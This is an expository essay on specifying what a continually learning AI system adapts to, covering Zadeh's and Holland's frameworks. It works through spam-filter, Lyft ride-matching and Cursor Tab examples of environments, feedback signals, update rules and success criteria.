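# How to Specify What a Continually Learning AI System Adapts To

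## What an adaptive system is and what must be stated about it

An adaptive system changes its own structure in response to its environment. Immune systems, financial markets and some computer programs are examples. In AI, learning that continues during deployment is usually called continual learning. The alternative is a frozen system, whose structure does not change in use. A developer trains a model, saves it and serves the saved version to everyone, and nothing people type into it changes the model.

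Anyone who builds, buys or oversees a continually learning system needs to know what it is adapting to, which is rarely clear from a one-line description. A specification is a written statement that should make this clear. It has seven fields: environment, inputs, structures, update rule, memory, limits and success criterion.

The distinction between learning and frozen systems predates current machine learning. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), an encyclopedia article, defines a learning system as anything that uses information from one interaction with its environment to do better in later ones. Some of these systems use feedback to improve continuously, while others stop training at a definite point and only perform after that. The article also separates adaptive classifiers (programs that sort items into classes using rules that change with experience) from nonadaptive ones, whose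 rules stay fixed and which it does not count as learning systems.

A frozen chatbot still gives different answers to different questions, and it can use a name that the user typed ten lines earlier. Whether this is adaptation depends on what counts as a change. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) discusses the case of a policy, which is the mapping from what a system receives to what it does. The policy adapts if any change in output counts, but if only a change in the mapping counts, it is a fixed function that returns the same action whenever it gets the same input. (Abel and others had proved a general version of this in 2023, in the paper that formally defines continual reinforcement learning.) Anyone who calls a system frozen must therefore list which parts are frozen. A language model that rewrites a notebook after every conversation is not a frozen system,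 even if its weights, the numbers that training sets inside the network, never change.

Suppose a program retrains a spam filter every night on the messages that users rescued from the spam folder by clicking "not spam". The provider could truthfully say that the filter learns from users, but that leaves open whether it is following changes in the mail or the habits of the few people who ever open their spam folder. A spammer with five hundred accounts can also click "not spam" on his own advertisements, and his clicks look like everyone else's. The provider's description also omits that the filter gets no report of the spam it missed, since nobody clicks "not spam" on a message that is already in the inbox. Even after years of learning from users, the filter would not have learned from their clicks to catch a new kind of spam.

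### Adaptive to what

Control engineers had the same problem in the 1950s and 1960s, when they began building controllers that changed their own settings and could not agree on which to call "adaptive". Some definitions required acceptable performance despite change. Under Glorioso's definition, which *Models of Learning Systems* reproduces, a system is adaptive if it responds acceptably, by some performance criterion, when its environment or internal structure changes. This definition is reasonable but incomplete, because it does not list the changes.

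The electrical engineer Lotfi Zadeh put the list into the definition. For Zadeh (1963), in *On the definition of adaptivity*, a system is adaptive only relative to two things: a family of sources, meaning the various things that might be feeding the system its inputs, and a set of performances that one is willing to accept. The system is adaptive relative to that family and that set if it performs acceptably with every source in the family. In symbols, let Γ be the family, W the set of acceptable performances, and P(γ) the system's performance with source γ. The system is adaptive relative to Γ and W exactly when

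P(γ) ∈ W for every γ in Γ.

The word "every" does most of the work. Suppose the provider will accept a filter that misses at most 5% of spam and wrongly stops at most 3% of legitimate mail, and suppose that two weeks of nightly updates lead to these (invented) results:

| Source of mail and clicks | Spam missed | Legitimate mail stopped | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mail | 2.5% | 2.0% | yes |
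| Shops redesign their newsletters | 2.7% | 2.4% | yes |
| A new kind of spam appears | 18% | 2.0% | no |
| Spammers click "not spam" on their own mail | 9% | 1.9% | no |

The same filter is adaptive relative to the family that contains only ordinary mail and redesigned newsletters, but not relative to the family of all four sources.

Every system is therefore adaptive to something. Even a brick is adaptive if Γ contains only a single source that it handles well, or if W includes every possible performance. Abel and colleagues quote Zadeh's conclusion that what matters is what a system is adaptive to, not whether it is adaptive. *Adaptive Control Theory*, an article in Pergamon's *Encyclopaedia of Linguistics, Information and Control*, describes adaptiveness as a relation between the controller, the system it controls and the controller's purpose. The designer or observer assigns the purpose,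 so every controller is adaptive from some point of view. The article's best example is the simple servo, a device that keeps changing its output voltage to reduce an error. If each fixed voltage is treated as a separate control policy, the servo is an adaptive controller that selects a new policy at every moment. The article does not present this looseness as a defect. Once people agree on the classes, they can use well-defined procedures to determine how adaptive a controller is, and much of the early controversy arose because engineers each thought their own classes obvious.

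One objection to Zadeh's definition is that it doesn't require anything to change. A frozen filter good enough for every source in the family would satisfy it. *Adaptive Control Theory* meets the same problem in its own definitions and describes such a case as "just a very good, but static, controller". It therefore gives a stricter definition, under which a controller is "really adaptive" to a task if it fails at first and then, as the task repeats, becomes satisfactory and stays so. The filter in the table above does not meet this definition on ordinary mail, because it handled that mail satisfactorily from the start. It might meet it on the newsletters if, for example, it stopped 7% of legitimate mail on the first day after the redesign and came down to 2.4% over the fortnight. A system that learns in use has to change its structure, and somebody has to state the environments and the performance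 relative to which that change counts as adaptation. The statement should also include a deadline, because a controller that eventually succeeds may take too long to be useful.

The same article adds a distinction that Zadeh's condition passes over and that matters a good deal when learning never stops. A controller is potentially adaptive to a set of tasks if it could settle into satisfactory performance on any one of them, given that task over and over. A shoe is potentially adaptive to feet in this sense. Having taken the shape of one foot, it may be no use for another. A controller is compatibly adaptive if it keeps this potential whatever tasks it has already been through. Write P(T) for the set of internal states from which the controller is potentially adaptive to the task set T, and σ(s, u) for the state it reaches from state s after the sequence of tasks u. Then it is compatibly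 adaptive in state s when

σ(s, u) ∈ P(T) for every sequence u of tasks from T.

Joint adaptivity is stronger still, because settling into one task eventually leaves the controller satisfactory on all of them. According to the article, this is often trivial in practice, since tasks that one setting can satisfy hardly need to be told apart, and compatible adaptivity is closest to what people ordinarily mean by "adaptivity". A spam filter that learns to recognize Christmas newsletters in December, and can then no longer learn to recognize tax letters in January, lacks compatible adaptivity. A specification therefore has to list the environments and state whether the system will meet one of them or several in succession.

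### Holland's framework

Zadeh's definition treats the system as a closed box. It relates sources to performance but doesn't describe what changes inside the system or how. The most useful early work on those changes is *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975, expanded in 1992) by John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan. Holland is best known for genetic algorithms, search methods that breed and select candidate solutions in imitation of evolution. In a retrospective on his career, Forrest and Mitchell (2016) describe these algorithms as an offshoot of a larger plan for a theory of adaptation that would serve biology and economics as much as computing. They also report his view that adaptive systems never reach a final optimum and that a system in stable equilibrium is essentially dead. Most of his contemporaries in those fields were trying to solve for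 the equilibrium. Holland's emphasis is right for a continually learning system, because we need to describe a process that may have no finished product.

Brownlee's *Devising New Algorithms* summarises the formal framework from the second chapter, using one letter for each object. At each time step t, the system has a structure A_t from the set A of attainable structures. It sits in an environment e from a range E of possible environments, and E can also represent the system's uncertainty about its environment. The environment acts on the system through an input from a set I of possible inputs. An adaptive plan s then selects and applies an operator from a set O to turn A_t into A_{t+1}. The system may also retain part of its past inputs as a memory M. A payoff function U gives each structure a number for how well it performs in the environment. S is the set of available plans, and X is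 a criterion for ranking them across the environments in E.

Brownlee blended Holland's presentation with a more concise one from Kenneth De Jong's doctoral thesis of 1975, so a reader who turns to the glossary of symbols at the back of Holland's book should be ready for some different letters. The objects matter more than the alphabet. Holland attached them to seven questions, which run as follows in paraphrase:

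| Question | Letter |
|---|---|
| To which parts of its environment is the system adapting? | E |
| How does the environment act on the system? | I |
| Which structures are adapting? | A |
| What are the mechanisms of the adaptation? | O |
| What does the system keep of its past dealings with the environment, beyond what the present structure already sums up? | M |
| What limits does the adaptive process have? | S |
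| How should one compare different adaptive processes, or hypotheses about them? | X |

The payoff U, the input I and the criterion X are easily confused because all three relate to how well things are going. U is the payoff of one structure in one environment, whether or not anyone measures it. I is what the plan receives, which may include only a little information about U. X is the standard for judging plans, meaning whole ways of adapting, across the range of environments, rather than for judging individual structures. A plan can do poorly in calm conditions and very well in rough ones, and whoever chooses X decides how much each should count.

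Holland allowed the structures in the set A to be at any level of abstraction, so defining A also involves choosing a level. D. J. Cavicchio, who applied the framework in a 1970 thesis, found it useful to split the set into codes, the devices they describe, and the mapping between them. According to Brownlee, several codes may map to one device, or one code to several devices. In a neural network, likewise, two different sets of weights can produce identical behaviour, so a change in the weights does not show that the behaviour has changed.

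According to Forrest and Mitchell, the most controversial issue in Holland's theory is how far experiments or proofs can show that real adaptive systems obey the principles he proposed. The seven questions would be just as useful if his theorems were wrong, because they do not predict how adaptation proceeds. They list what one has to know to say which adaptive process is under discussion.

### The spam filter, field by field

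We can answer all seven questions for the nightly filter by inventing some details. On an ordinary day the provider handles 1,000 messages, of which 400 are spam. The filter scores each message and sends those above a fixed threshold to the spam folder. It catches 390 of the spam messages and wrongly sends 12 legitimate ones there.

The environment family consists of the people who do the clicking and the mail that will reach these accounts over the next year, including redesigned newsletters and other changes in legitimate mail. An accurate entry leaves out new kinds of spam because the filter, as designed, has no way to adapt to them. Including them would require changing the next entry too, for instance by adding a "report spam" button to the inbox.

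The input signal is what reaches the update process after collection, filtering and conversion. For the spam filter to receive a correction, a user has to open the spam folder, notice a wrongly stopped message and click. The program then removes duplicate clicks and labels the message "legitimate". If users find one in four of the wrongly stopped messages, the day's 12 errors of that kind produce three clicks, while the ten missed spam messages produce no input. *Adaptive Control Theory* distinguishes open-loop adaptive controllers, which identify the condition they are in and apply the policy meant for it, from closed-loop ones, which measure how their policies are doing and correct them. It illustrates the difference by reversing the sign of the input, which makes a simple servo oscillate, while a human operator in a tracking task reverses his response in under half a second. The spam filter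 is closed-loop only for wrongly stopped messages, because it receives no signal about missed spam.

The structures are the classifier's weights and nothing else. The threshold stays where the provider set it.

The update rule runs at two o'clock every morning. It starts from the current weights and adjusts them to increase the share of the last thirty days' rescued messages that the filter would now let through. That share is the reward, the general term for whatever number an update rule is designed to increase. The program saves the adjusted weights as a new checkpoint, which is one saved version of a model's weights, and uses it to sort the next day's mail.

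Only some of the clicks in the store are on-policy, meaning that they came from the same version of the model that the program is updating. Yesterday's checkpoint sorted yesterday's mail, so a click on one of yesterday's messages is on-policy when the program updates that checkpoint tonight. A user back from holiday who rescues a three-week-old message is correcting a version that the provider has since replaced about twenty times, and the current filter may no longer make that mistake. Most of the clicks in a thirty-day store come from earlier versions.

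The retained memory is the thirty-day store. Each weight also carries some trace of much older clicks, but Holland's question about memory excludes whatever the structure already summarizes. The distinction matters if a user asks the provider to delete her messages, because the program can remove them from the store but their effect on the weights remains. Memory and structure cannot always be separated this clearly.

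The program may not change the threshold or the separate rule that blocks known malware. Before a new checkpoint goes into service, it must also catch at least 95% of a fixed archive of 5,000 old spam messages. If it fails, the provider keeps the previous day's checkpoint. A filter that let every message through would earn the highest possible reward, because it would let through all the rescued ones, and only the archive test in the nightly procedure would reject it.

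The last thing to state is the success criterion, the standard for judging one whole way of adapting better than another. Suppose the provider counts one point for each spam message in an inbox and ten points for each legitimate message in the spam folder, and wants the total low. The present filter scores 10 + 12 × 10 = 130 points a day, and the filter that lets everything through scores 400. Letting everything through earns a higher reward but is worse by this standard, so a specification has to distinguish the reward from the success criterion.

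Since the criterion is for ways of adapting, it also has to settle questions such as whether to retrain nightly or weekly. Suppose nightly retraining has an average cost of 140 points a day while the mail is stable, because it fits the filter to stray clicks, and 170 while legitimate senders keep changing their layouts. For weekly retraining, the figures are 110 and 260. If the two conditions are equally common, nightly retraining has the lower average cost, 155 points against 185. If the mail is stable nine days in ten, weekly retraining does, with 125 against 143. "Low cost" therefore becomes a criterion only when the provider adds how often it expects each condition, or decides to judge by the worst one.

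### The blank specification

Emptied of the spam filter, the form looks like this.

| Field | What the writer enters |
|---|---|
| Environment | The environment family: the set of environments in which the system has to perform acceptably, and whether it will meet one of them or several in turn |
| Inputs | Every signal that reaches the update process, with the steps of collection, filtering and conversion on the way |
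| Structures | Everything in the system that experience can change: weights, stored notes, prompts, tools, code |
| Update rule | The operations that can change a structure, the rule that decides which of them runs and when, and the reward, if there is one |
| Memory | The part of past interaction that the system keeps and that can affect later behaviour or later updates |
| Limits | What an update may not change, and how far it may change the rest |
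| Success criterion | The standard for judging one whole way of adapting better than another, with the environments and the stretch of time it covers |

The form follows Holland's questions closely but not exactly. His question about mechanisms covers only the operators, and he treats the plan that chooses among them as a separate object. The form puts both under the update rule, because readers learn little from a list of possible changes unless they know what triggers each one.

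The larger departure from Holland is in the limits field. Holland's question about limits concerns S, the set of available plans. For the spam filter, S might be every retraining schedule possible with a linear classifier and one night's computing time. This restriction on the designer's choices belongs in the field. But a plan from S can still wreck the malware rule or drift towards letting everything through once it is running, unless the designer defined S to prevent this. The limits field therefore also covers restrictions on the updates themselves: parts that no update may alter, caps on the size of a change, and tests that a new checkpoint must pass before it goes into service. This is closer in spirit to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, for whom adaptation meant keeping certain essential variables within bounds.

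## Drawing the boundary and naming the environment

Filling in the environment field takes four steps.

1. Draw the boundary, the line between the system and its environment.
2. List the variables outside the line that could affect how well the system does.
3. Mark each variable as tracked (the system should follow its changes), assumed constant, or influenced by the system. A variable can be both tracked and influenced.
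4. State the environment family, including the kinds of change it allows.

In the spam filter, the program that removes duplicate clicks could go on either side of the boundary. The choice affects what anyone can prove or promise about the filter, but not how it runs.

### One algorithm, two guarantees

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) starts with programs that learn to play video games. Their designers usually shrink the screen image before feeding it to the network, and this step can count as part of the game or part of the player. The paper's smallest example is a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step. The learner observes a context, takes an action and receives a reward. There are two equally likely contexts, A and B, and one action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner has a fixed set of candidate reward functions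 and picks the one with the lowest squared error on the data. Here the set contains a single function, which predicts 0.5 in both contexts.

Suppose the information that distinguishes A from B is lost before it reaches the learner, and we treat that loss as part of the environment. The problem then has one context, in which the action yields a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The learner's only function still predicts 0.5. The prediction, reward and squared error (0.25) on every data point are the same as before, so the algorithm behaves identically.

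Standard theory gives a lower bound on the average reward v that the learner's policy will earn:

v ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

Here v* is the best achievable average reward, which is 0.5. C depends on how thoroughly the data cover the available actions, and it is 1 because there is only one action. ε is the error from limited data or imperfect fitting, which Jiang sets to zero. ε_approx is the mean squared gap between the true reward function and the nearest function in the learner's set. Under the one-context description, the true expected reward is 0.5, the gap is zero, and the guaranteed value is 0.5. Under the two-context description, the true rewards are 1 and 0, so the prediction is off by 0.5 each time, ε_approx is 0.25, and the guaranteed value is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. That guarantee is worthless because no reward in this problem is below zero. Under either description, the learner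 earns 0.5 on average because it has only one action.

A spam filter gives a toy example of the same problem. Suppose half the recipients of a newsletter want it and the filter reads only the text. If the description of the environment includes each person's taste, the filter is wrong about half of them. If the description includes only the text, taste is a matter of chance and a score of 0.5 is correct.

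Jiang's remedy is to stop asking whether the prediction is right in each context, since the contexts depend on where one draws the line. He asks instead for a function f* in the learner's set that meets two conditions. The averaging condition is that, over every mix of contexts and actions that the learner's candidate policies could produce, the mean prediction equals the mean reward. The loss condition is that, on the training distribution, any other function f′ in the set has a higher squared loss than f*, by exactly the mean squared difference between the two:

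L(f′) − L(f*) = ‖f′ − f*‖²

Both conditions use only averages of the functions' outputs over data that arise naturally, so moving the boundary does not affect either condition. If the data also cover those mixes well enough, the guarantee becomes v ≥ v(f*) − 2√(Cε), where v(f*) is the average reward of the policy that f* recommends. Under either description of the bandit, the constant function 0.5 meets both conditions and the guaranteed value is 0.5.

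The averaging condition alone would not be enough. Jiang gives a variant in which both contexts give a reward of 0.5 and the set contains two functions. One predicts 1 and 0, which is right on average but has a squared loss of 0.25. The other predicts 0.6 for both contexts and has a squared loss of 0.01, so the algorithm picks it even though it fails the averaging condition.

The new guarantee compares the learner with f*, a member of the learner's own set, instead of with the best achievable reward. Jiang rightly makes this change because the best achievable reward also depends on where the boundary is drawn. If the random number generator of a simulated game counts as part of the visible state, the best policy predicts every random event, and no real player can match it. The average reward of one fixed policy does not have this problem, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy.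 Jiang does not want theorists to discard boundary-dependent analyses, which are mathematically easier. But anyone who promises performance "within 5% of optimal" in a specification has to state the boundary, and a measured error rate is safer to promise.

There is no accepted rule for where to draw the boundary between a system and its environment. Reinforcement learning has a standard model of an environment but not of an agent, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the boundary among the field's open questions. The paper on frame-dependence argues that whether something counts as an agent at all may depend on a choice of this kind. A workable convention is to count as part of the system whatever its operators can change without asking anyone else. The click-cleaning program then belongs to the filter, and a bug in it is a fault in the system.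 If the program were counted as part of the environment, the same bug would be recorded as a change in the users.

### An environment that nobody can reset

The standard guarantee of 0.5 assumes that the learner's set contains the true reward function. Checking this assumption requires seeing the same context several times and comparing the rewards. Jiang proves that with naturally occurring data, in which a context may never repeat, no algorithm can reliably do better than guessing whether the assumption holds. A deployed system cannot return to a context and sample it again, as a researcher with a simulator can.

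The usual model in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from numerical rewards) fits this badly. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the next action determine the probabilities of what happens next, regardless of how the state came about. Researchers commonly add that the learner can restart, or can find its way back to earlier states. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, reject those assumptions for systems that go on learning, and use a model in which the environment is a function e of the whole past:

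e : H × A → Δ(O)

H is the set of all finite histories of actions and observations, A is the set of actions, and Δ(O) is the set of probability distributions over observations. Given the history so far and the next action, e gives the probabilities of the next observation. After a history h, the system faces a new function, e_h(h′, a) = e(h·h′, a), where h·h′ means h followed by h′. This function has the same form as e, so each step puts the system in a new environment. Suppose the filter hides a shop's newsletter for a month and the customer stops shopping there. Switching to a better checkpoint does not restore the earlier environment, in which she would have retrieved the newsletter.

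A model this general assumes almost nothing, which leaves a learner with little to rely on. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) points out that learning is impossible in an arbitrarily changing environment because there is no consistent signal to learn from. Bowling and Elelimy avoid this problem by making claims only in hindsight, comparing the system's reward with what some alternative would have received in the situations that actually arose. But a developer has to promise something beforehand, so the environment family has to limit how the environment can change.

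The review by Khetarpal and colleagues lists several such restrictions. One is a speed limit. If f(i, t) is the quantity of interest for input i at time t, then

|f(i, t) − f(i, t′)| < C|t − t′|

for some constant C. A provider might write that the share of mail from unfamiliar senders moves by less than one percentage point a day. Another restriction lets the environment change abruptly but requires it to stay constant between changes, as newsletters do between redesigns. A third allows any pattern of change within a fixed total budget. Or the changes may be large but confined to a few variables, and then the list of variables assumed constant is an important part of the promise.

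The reader needs to know which variables change and how fast, and writing "non-stationary" in the environment field doesn't tell them. The same review shows that a decision process whose rules change over time is equivalent to one with fixed rules and a hidden clock, so whether the environment changes depends partly on how it is described.

### Four sources of change

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) identifies four sources of change after deployment, which are useful for checking whether the list of variables is complete.

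The system's own actions are one source of change in its environment. A recommender that keeps offering the same kind of content changes what its users like, which changes how they react later. Research on performative prediction studies how predictions affect the outcomes they predict. Any variable that the system's actions affect in this way is marked "influenced".

Outside dynamics, such as seasons, ageing hardware, markets and new regulations, would go on changing even if the system were switched off. The developer has to decide whether to track each one or assume it is constant, and should only assume that after checking.

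Goals change when the people in charge revise their priorities or safety rules. Behaviour that was good can then become an error even if the environment stays the same. The environment field should name who can make such a change, while the goal belongs under the success criterion.

Novelty, the remaining source, covers sequences of actions and observations that training never included. It overlaps with the others, since a new regulation may be both an outside change and a novelty. It also depends on the system, because a kind of spam missing from one filter's training may have been included in another's. Although developers cannot list unforeseen variables, they can state where the environment family ends and what the system should do beyond that point.

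Khetarpal and colleagues classify change by its cause. Passive change does not depend on the system's behaviour, active change does, and hybrid change has both causes. They report that the clear majority of experiments on continual reinforcement learning use passive change. Deployed systems often face hybrid change. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a balance between drivers and riders that shifts with outside demand and with how Uber's own matching moves drivers. A method that did well on passive benchmarks has not been tested on change that its own behaviour helps cause.

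Marking a variable as tracked is not enough. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) survey systems that adapt through stored context while their weights stay fixed, and ask what changes, how the change unfolds, and how observable it is. The answers matter for any adaptive system because they determine which old evidence is still useful. Last year's data are misleading after a permanent change, but they become useful again if the old condition returns every December. If the change is hidden, the system must first infer from its results that something has changed.

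### Lyft's ride matching

The ride-hailing company Lyft rolled out a continually learning system across its service in 2021. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the first documented ride-matching algorithm that learns in real time. Every few seconds, Lyft gathers the waiting requests and available drivers, gives each possible pair a weight that changes as the system learns, and chooses the set of matches with the highest total weight.

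It does so through an estimate V(s) of what a driver at a given place and time will go on to earn over the following hours. If one driver who logs on in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate for that place and time is $225. After each match the program makes the correction

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γ^d V(s′) − V(s))

where r is the fare, s′ the destination, d the length of the trip, γ a discount on later earnings and α the learning rate. Take a place worth $30, a fare of $20, a destination worth $25 after discounting, and α = 0.1 (invented numbers). The estimate rises to 30 + 0.1 × (20 + 25 − 30) = $31.50. An idle driver brings in no fare, so the estimate for that place sinks a little. The weight of a match is the extra money the driver can expect from it, including the advantage or disadvantage of ending up at the destination, with an allowance for cancellations.

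Lyft's team built its model around one driver because treating the whole matching system as the agent gave far too many combinations of possible actions. In that model, all the other drivers are part of the environment, even though the platform dispatches them too. The platform is the better boundary for a specification, because Lyft deployed one matching system with one shared set of estimates. The algorithms for coupons and driver incentives are then outside the boundary, although Lyft also owns them. Azagirre and colleagues mention that the new matching could have unintended effects on other parts of the company, and that many teams had to agree before the launch.

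On their description, part of the environment field might read as follows.

| Variable | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of available drivers | Tracked and influenced | Every match takes a driver somewhere else |
| Ride requests by place and hour | Tracked and influenced | Commuting and holidays move them, and so can waiting times |
| Fares | Tracked | They enter every update after a match |
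| Use of driver earnings to value a match | Assumed constant | Staff can change it, but the updates cannot |

Behdin and colleagues consider the system's own actions the main source of change at Lyft. Conditions outside the system also change. In Miami, the estimated value of a driver started the week of New Year's Eve near the previous week's level, rose above it on the 31st, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, and matched it again in the last two days. As examples of novelty, they suggest a popular concert or a huge conference. They consider changing goals only implicit in this case.

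Lyft could not test the system by giving half the riders the new matching and comparing them with the rest. Both halves draw on the same drivers, so a better spread of drivers would help everyone (see the first row of the table). Lyft instead used switchback tests, which turn the new method on and off for whole regions at a time. The team randomly assigned a block of hours to the new or the old method, gave the next block to the other, and reversed the pattern in a second week. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so the blocks had to be longer than four hours, and the analysts discarded the data on either side of each switch.

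The share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3%, the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%, and Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. Sébastien Martin, who co-wrote the paper, said in Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a Win-Win-Win* that there "weren't more people using Lyft" and that the gain came from making better use of the drivers.

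These results are good, but they are weaker evidence for continual learning than they look, because the experiment changed two things at once. The old method ignored where a match would leave the driver, while the new one took this into account and also kept learning. A forward-looking estimate trained in the spring and then frozen might have achieved much of the 13%. Behdin and colleagues credit the system's ability to adapt online, which could be right, but testing that would require a comparison with the same value function with its updates switched off. Blocks of a few hours are also too short to detect effects that build up over months, such as drivers leaving the platform.

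### When a fixed policy is enough

Behdin and colleagues use Lyft and the code editor Cursor to support the general claim that a deployed system should never stop learning if it cannot reach an optimal policy but still receives a reward. They call this situation measurable deployment. Their argument builds on the 2023 definition of continual reinforcement learning, under which a problem is continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. A system that can reach an optimal policy with the capacity, time and data it has can stop learning once it gets there. For a system that cannot, no policy within reach is best in every situation that may come up, but the system can keep using the reward to find where its current policy falls short. An agent that does this can keep improving, so on their account the best agent never stops learning.

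They make an exception for checkers, because a program solved the game in 2007 and further learning will not improve its win rate. More generally, they accept a fixed policy wherever the environment is within the system's capacity and resources. Anyone who marks every variable "assumed constant" is claiming that their system is in this position, and should plan for the learning to end.

They support the claim with a small experiment on a pendulum that an agent has to swing upright while rust stiffens the joint. One agent kept learning through a single run of 250,000 steps. They saved a checkpoint of it every 30,000 steps and ran each one without updates. The later checkpoints did as well as the learner when the joint was clean but fell behind when it rusted, because they had never learned the stronger pushes that the stiff joint required. The same trend appeared across 30 runs. Behdin and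 colleagues add that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap on a given problem. The result is convincing for a variable that is known to drift, with a reward that accurately reflects the damage.

The definition compares the best agents, so it doesn't establish that a particular deployed system should keep learning. An actual update rule may do worse than leaving the system alone. Retraining the spam filter nightly, for instance, did worse than retraining it weekly while the mail was stable. Behdin and colleagues accept scheduled retraining as a legitimate way to learn, but they object that people decide when it happens. For anyone overseeing the system, that control may be the main reason to prefer scheduled retraining.

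Behdin and colleagues also answer the objection that fixed policies are safer because one can test them thoroughly before release. They reply that fixed policies either degrade as the world changes or need human intervention, and that both carry risks. That is true, but a fixed policy at least remains the one that somebody tested. Behdin and colleagues themselves recommend continual monitoring and a fallback policy. They also limit their claim to rewards that the system can trust, since a worn sensor can corrupt everything learned from it. This limit excludes more than it seems to, including the spam filter, because a spammer with five hundred accounts can influence the reward it receives every night.

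### "Users" who never appear in the data

The typical error in the environment field is to write "users" when the data come only from users who respond. Lyft's updates use ride requests, driver positions and the outcomes of matches, so they include no data about someone who opens the app, checks the price and waiting time, and closes it without requesting a ride. An idle driver lowers the estimate whether the district is full of such people or empty. An accurate entry would therefore be "people who request rides" rather than "people who need rides".

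The error is visible when a measure taken from the respondents improves while a count of everyone else gets worse. Suppose 1,000 people in a district open the app one evening, 600 request a ride and 60 of those get no driver. The failure rate is 10%, and 540 people travel. A month later 1,000 people open the app again, but waiting times have put many of them off, so only 400 request a ride and 20 of those get no driver. The failure rate has halved to 5%, but 160 fewer people travel. (The figures are invented, and Lyft reported millions of additional rides, so nothing suggests this happened there.) Counting everyone who opened the app reveals the problem because that count doesn't depend on anyone requesting a ride.

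Developers can also check for the error before launch. They take a simulated day's data, make a copy with twice as many people who look at the price and leave, and run the update on both. If the two updates are identical, the system is not adapting to those people, and the environment field should not list them among the people the system tracks.

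## Recording what the system is told about its performance

A ride-matching system learns nothing from a user who looks at a price and closes the app. When a user does respond, several programs process the response before it changes a weight. One logs the event, and another may filter it out. If the event stays in the log, the developers' code attributes it to something the system did, converts it into a number and sets how much that number counts. Each stage affects what the system adapts to, so the inputs field needs an entry for each.

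| Stage | What to record | A choice from real coding software |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What a user can do that counts as a response | Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion |
| Logging | Which events the software stores, and how long it waits for them | Stop waiting after ten seconds |
| Filtering | Which entries the software throws away | Drop attempts that contain a malformed command |
| Attribution | Which action gets the credit or blame | Give every step of a long task the same final score |
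| Conversion | The number for each outcome, including no outcome | 0.75 for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection |
| Weighting | How much each number counts in the update | Count negative examples at 0.8 |

### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab is the autocomplete feature of the code editor Cursor. Whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, a model predicts the next change to the code. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the developer can accept it by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025), a company post, reports over 400 million requests a day and explains how Cursor trains the model on developers' responses to its predictions.

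Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. One solution is a separate model that predicts whether the user will accept a suggestion. GitHub's Copilot seems to have worked this way in 2022, computing a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and the user's response to the previous suggestion, and skipping anything that scored below 15%. Cursor built the threshold into the reward instead. In Jain's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

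0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive exactly when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes reward will show a suggestion when it estimates that p is above 25% and otherwise show nothing.

For any threshold τ, a reward of 1 − τ for acceptance and −τ for rejection gives an average of p − τ. For a 40% threshold, the rewards are 0.6 and −0.4. A suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance, which earned 0.05 under the original numbers, now loses 0.1, and the model learns to withhold it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two rewards, so 0.75 and −0.5 also give 40% (0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5 × 0.6). Changing −0.25 to −0.5 in a configuration file is more than a technical adjustment, because it raises the acceptance rate that makes a kind of suggestion worth showing from one in four to two in five.

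These numbers are a simplified illustration. Cursor's production reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more, so its actual threshold may not be 25%.

The reward is zero when the model shows nothing, but if a developer sees a suggestion and does nothing, somebody has to decide how to log that. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an open reproduction of Cursor's method, logs a rejection if the developer makes some other edit or hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. Suppose developers find 30% of a certain kind of suggestion useful but take more than ten seconds to read a fifth of the useful ones. The log then shows 24% acceptance, the average reward drops from 0.05 to −0.01, and the model learns to withhold suggestions that are useful often enough to show. This would probably affect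 long suggestions most. RLinf's experiment used a language model to score the suggestions, so it did not test the ten-second window on real users.

### Why the data have to be recent

Cursor updates the model with a policy gradient, a method that lets the model choose partly at random and then makes well-rewarded choices more likely. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the model takes action a when the code is in state s, and R(s, a) the reward. The direction in which the average reward J rises fastest is

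∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a)]

where E is an average over the states that users produce and the actions that the current model chooses. Logged suggestions give an unbiased estimate of this average only if the current model made them, which is why the method needs on-policy data.

An invented example shows how old data can push an update in the wrong direction. Suggestions A and B are alternatives for the same place in the code. Developers accept A 35% of the time and B 60% of the time, so with a 25% threshold their average rewards are 0.10 and 0.35. The current model shows A in 10% of cases, B in 80% and nothing in the rest, for an average reward of 0.29. A's average reward is lower than that, so the update should make A rarer. But if the data come from an older checkpoint that showed A in 80% of cases and B in 10%, the update makes A more common, because A appears so often in the data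 and its average reward is positive. If the model has one adjustable score per option, the estimated slope for A is about +0.07 instead of the correct −0.02.

Developers can correct for this by reweighting old data according to how likely the current model is to make the same choices, but the estimates become noisier as the current model diverges from the one that produced the data. Cursor instead collects new data quickly, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint and gather the data for the next step. Behdin and colleagues rightly attribute the need for fresh data to the chosen method rather than to the problem. Users' habits don't change every two hours, and a different update rule might work with older data.

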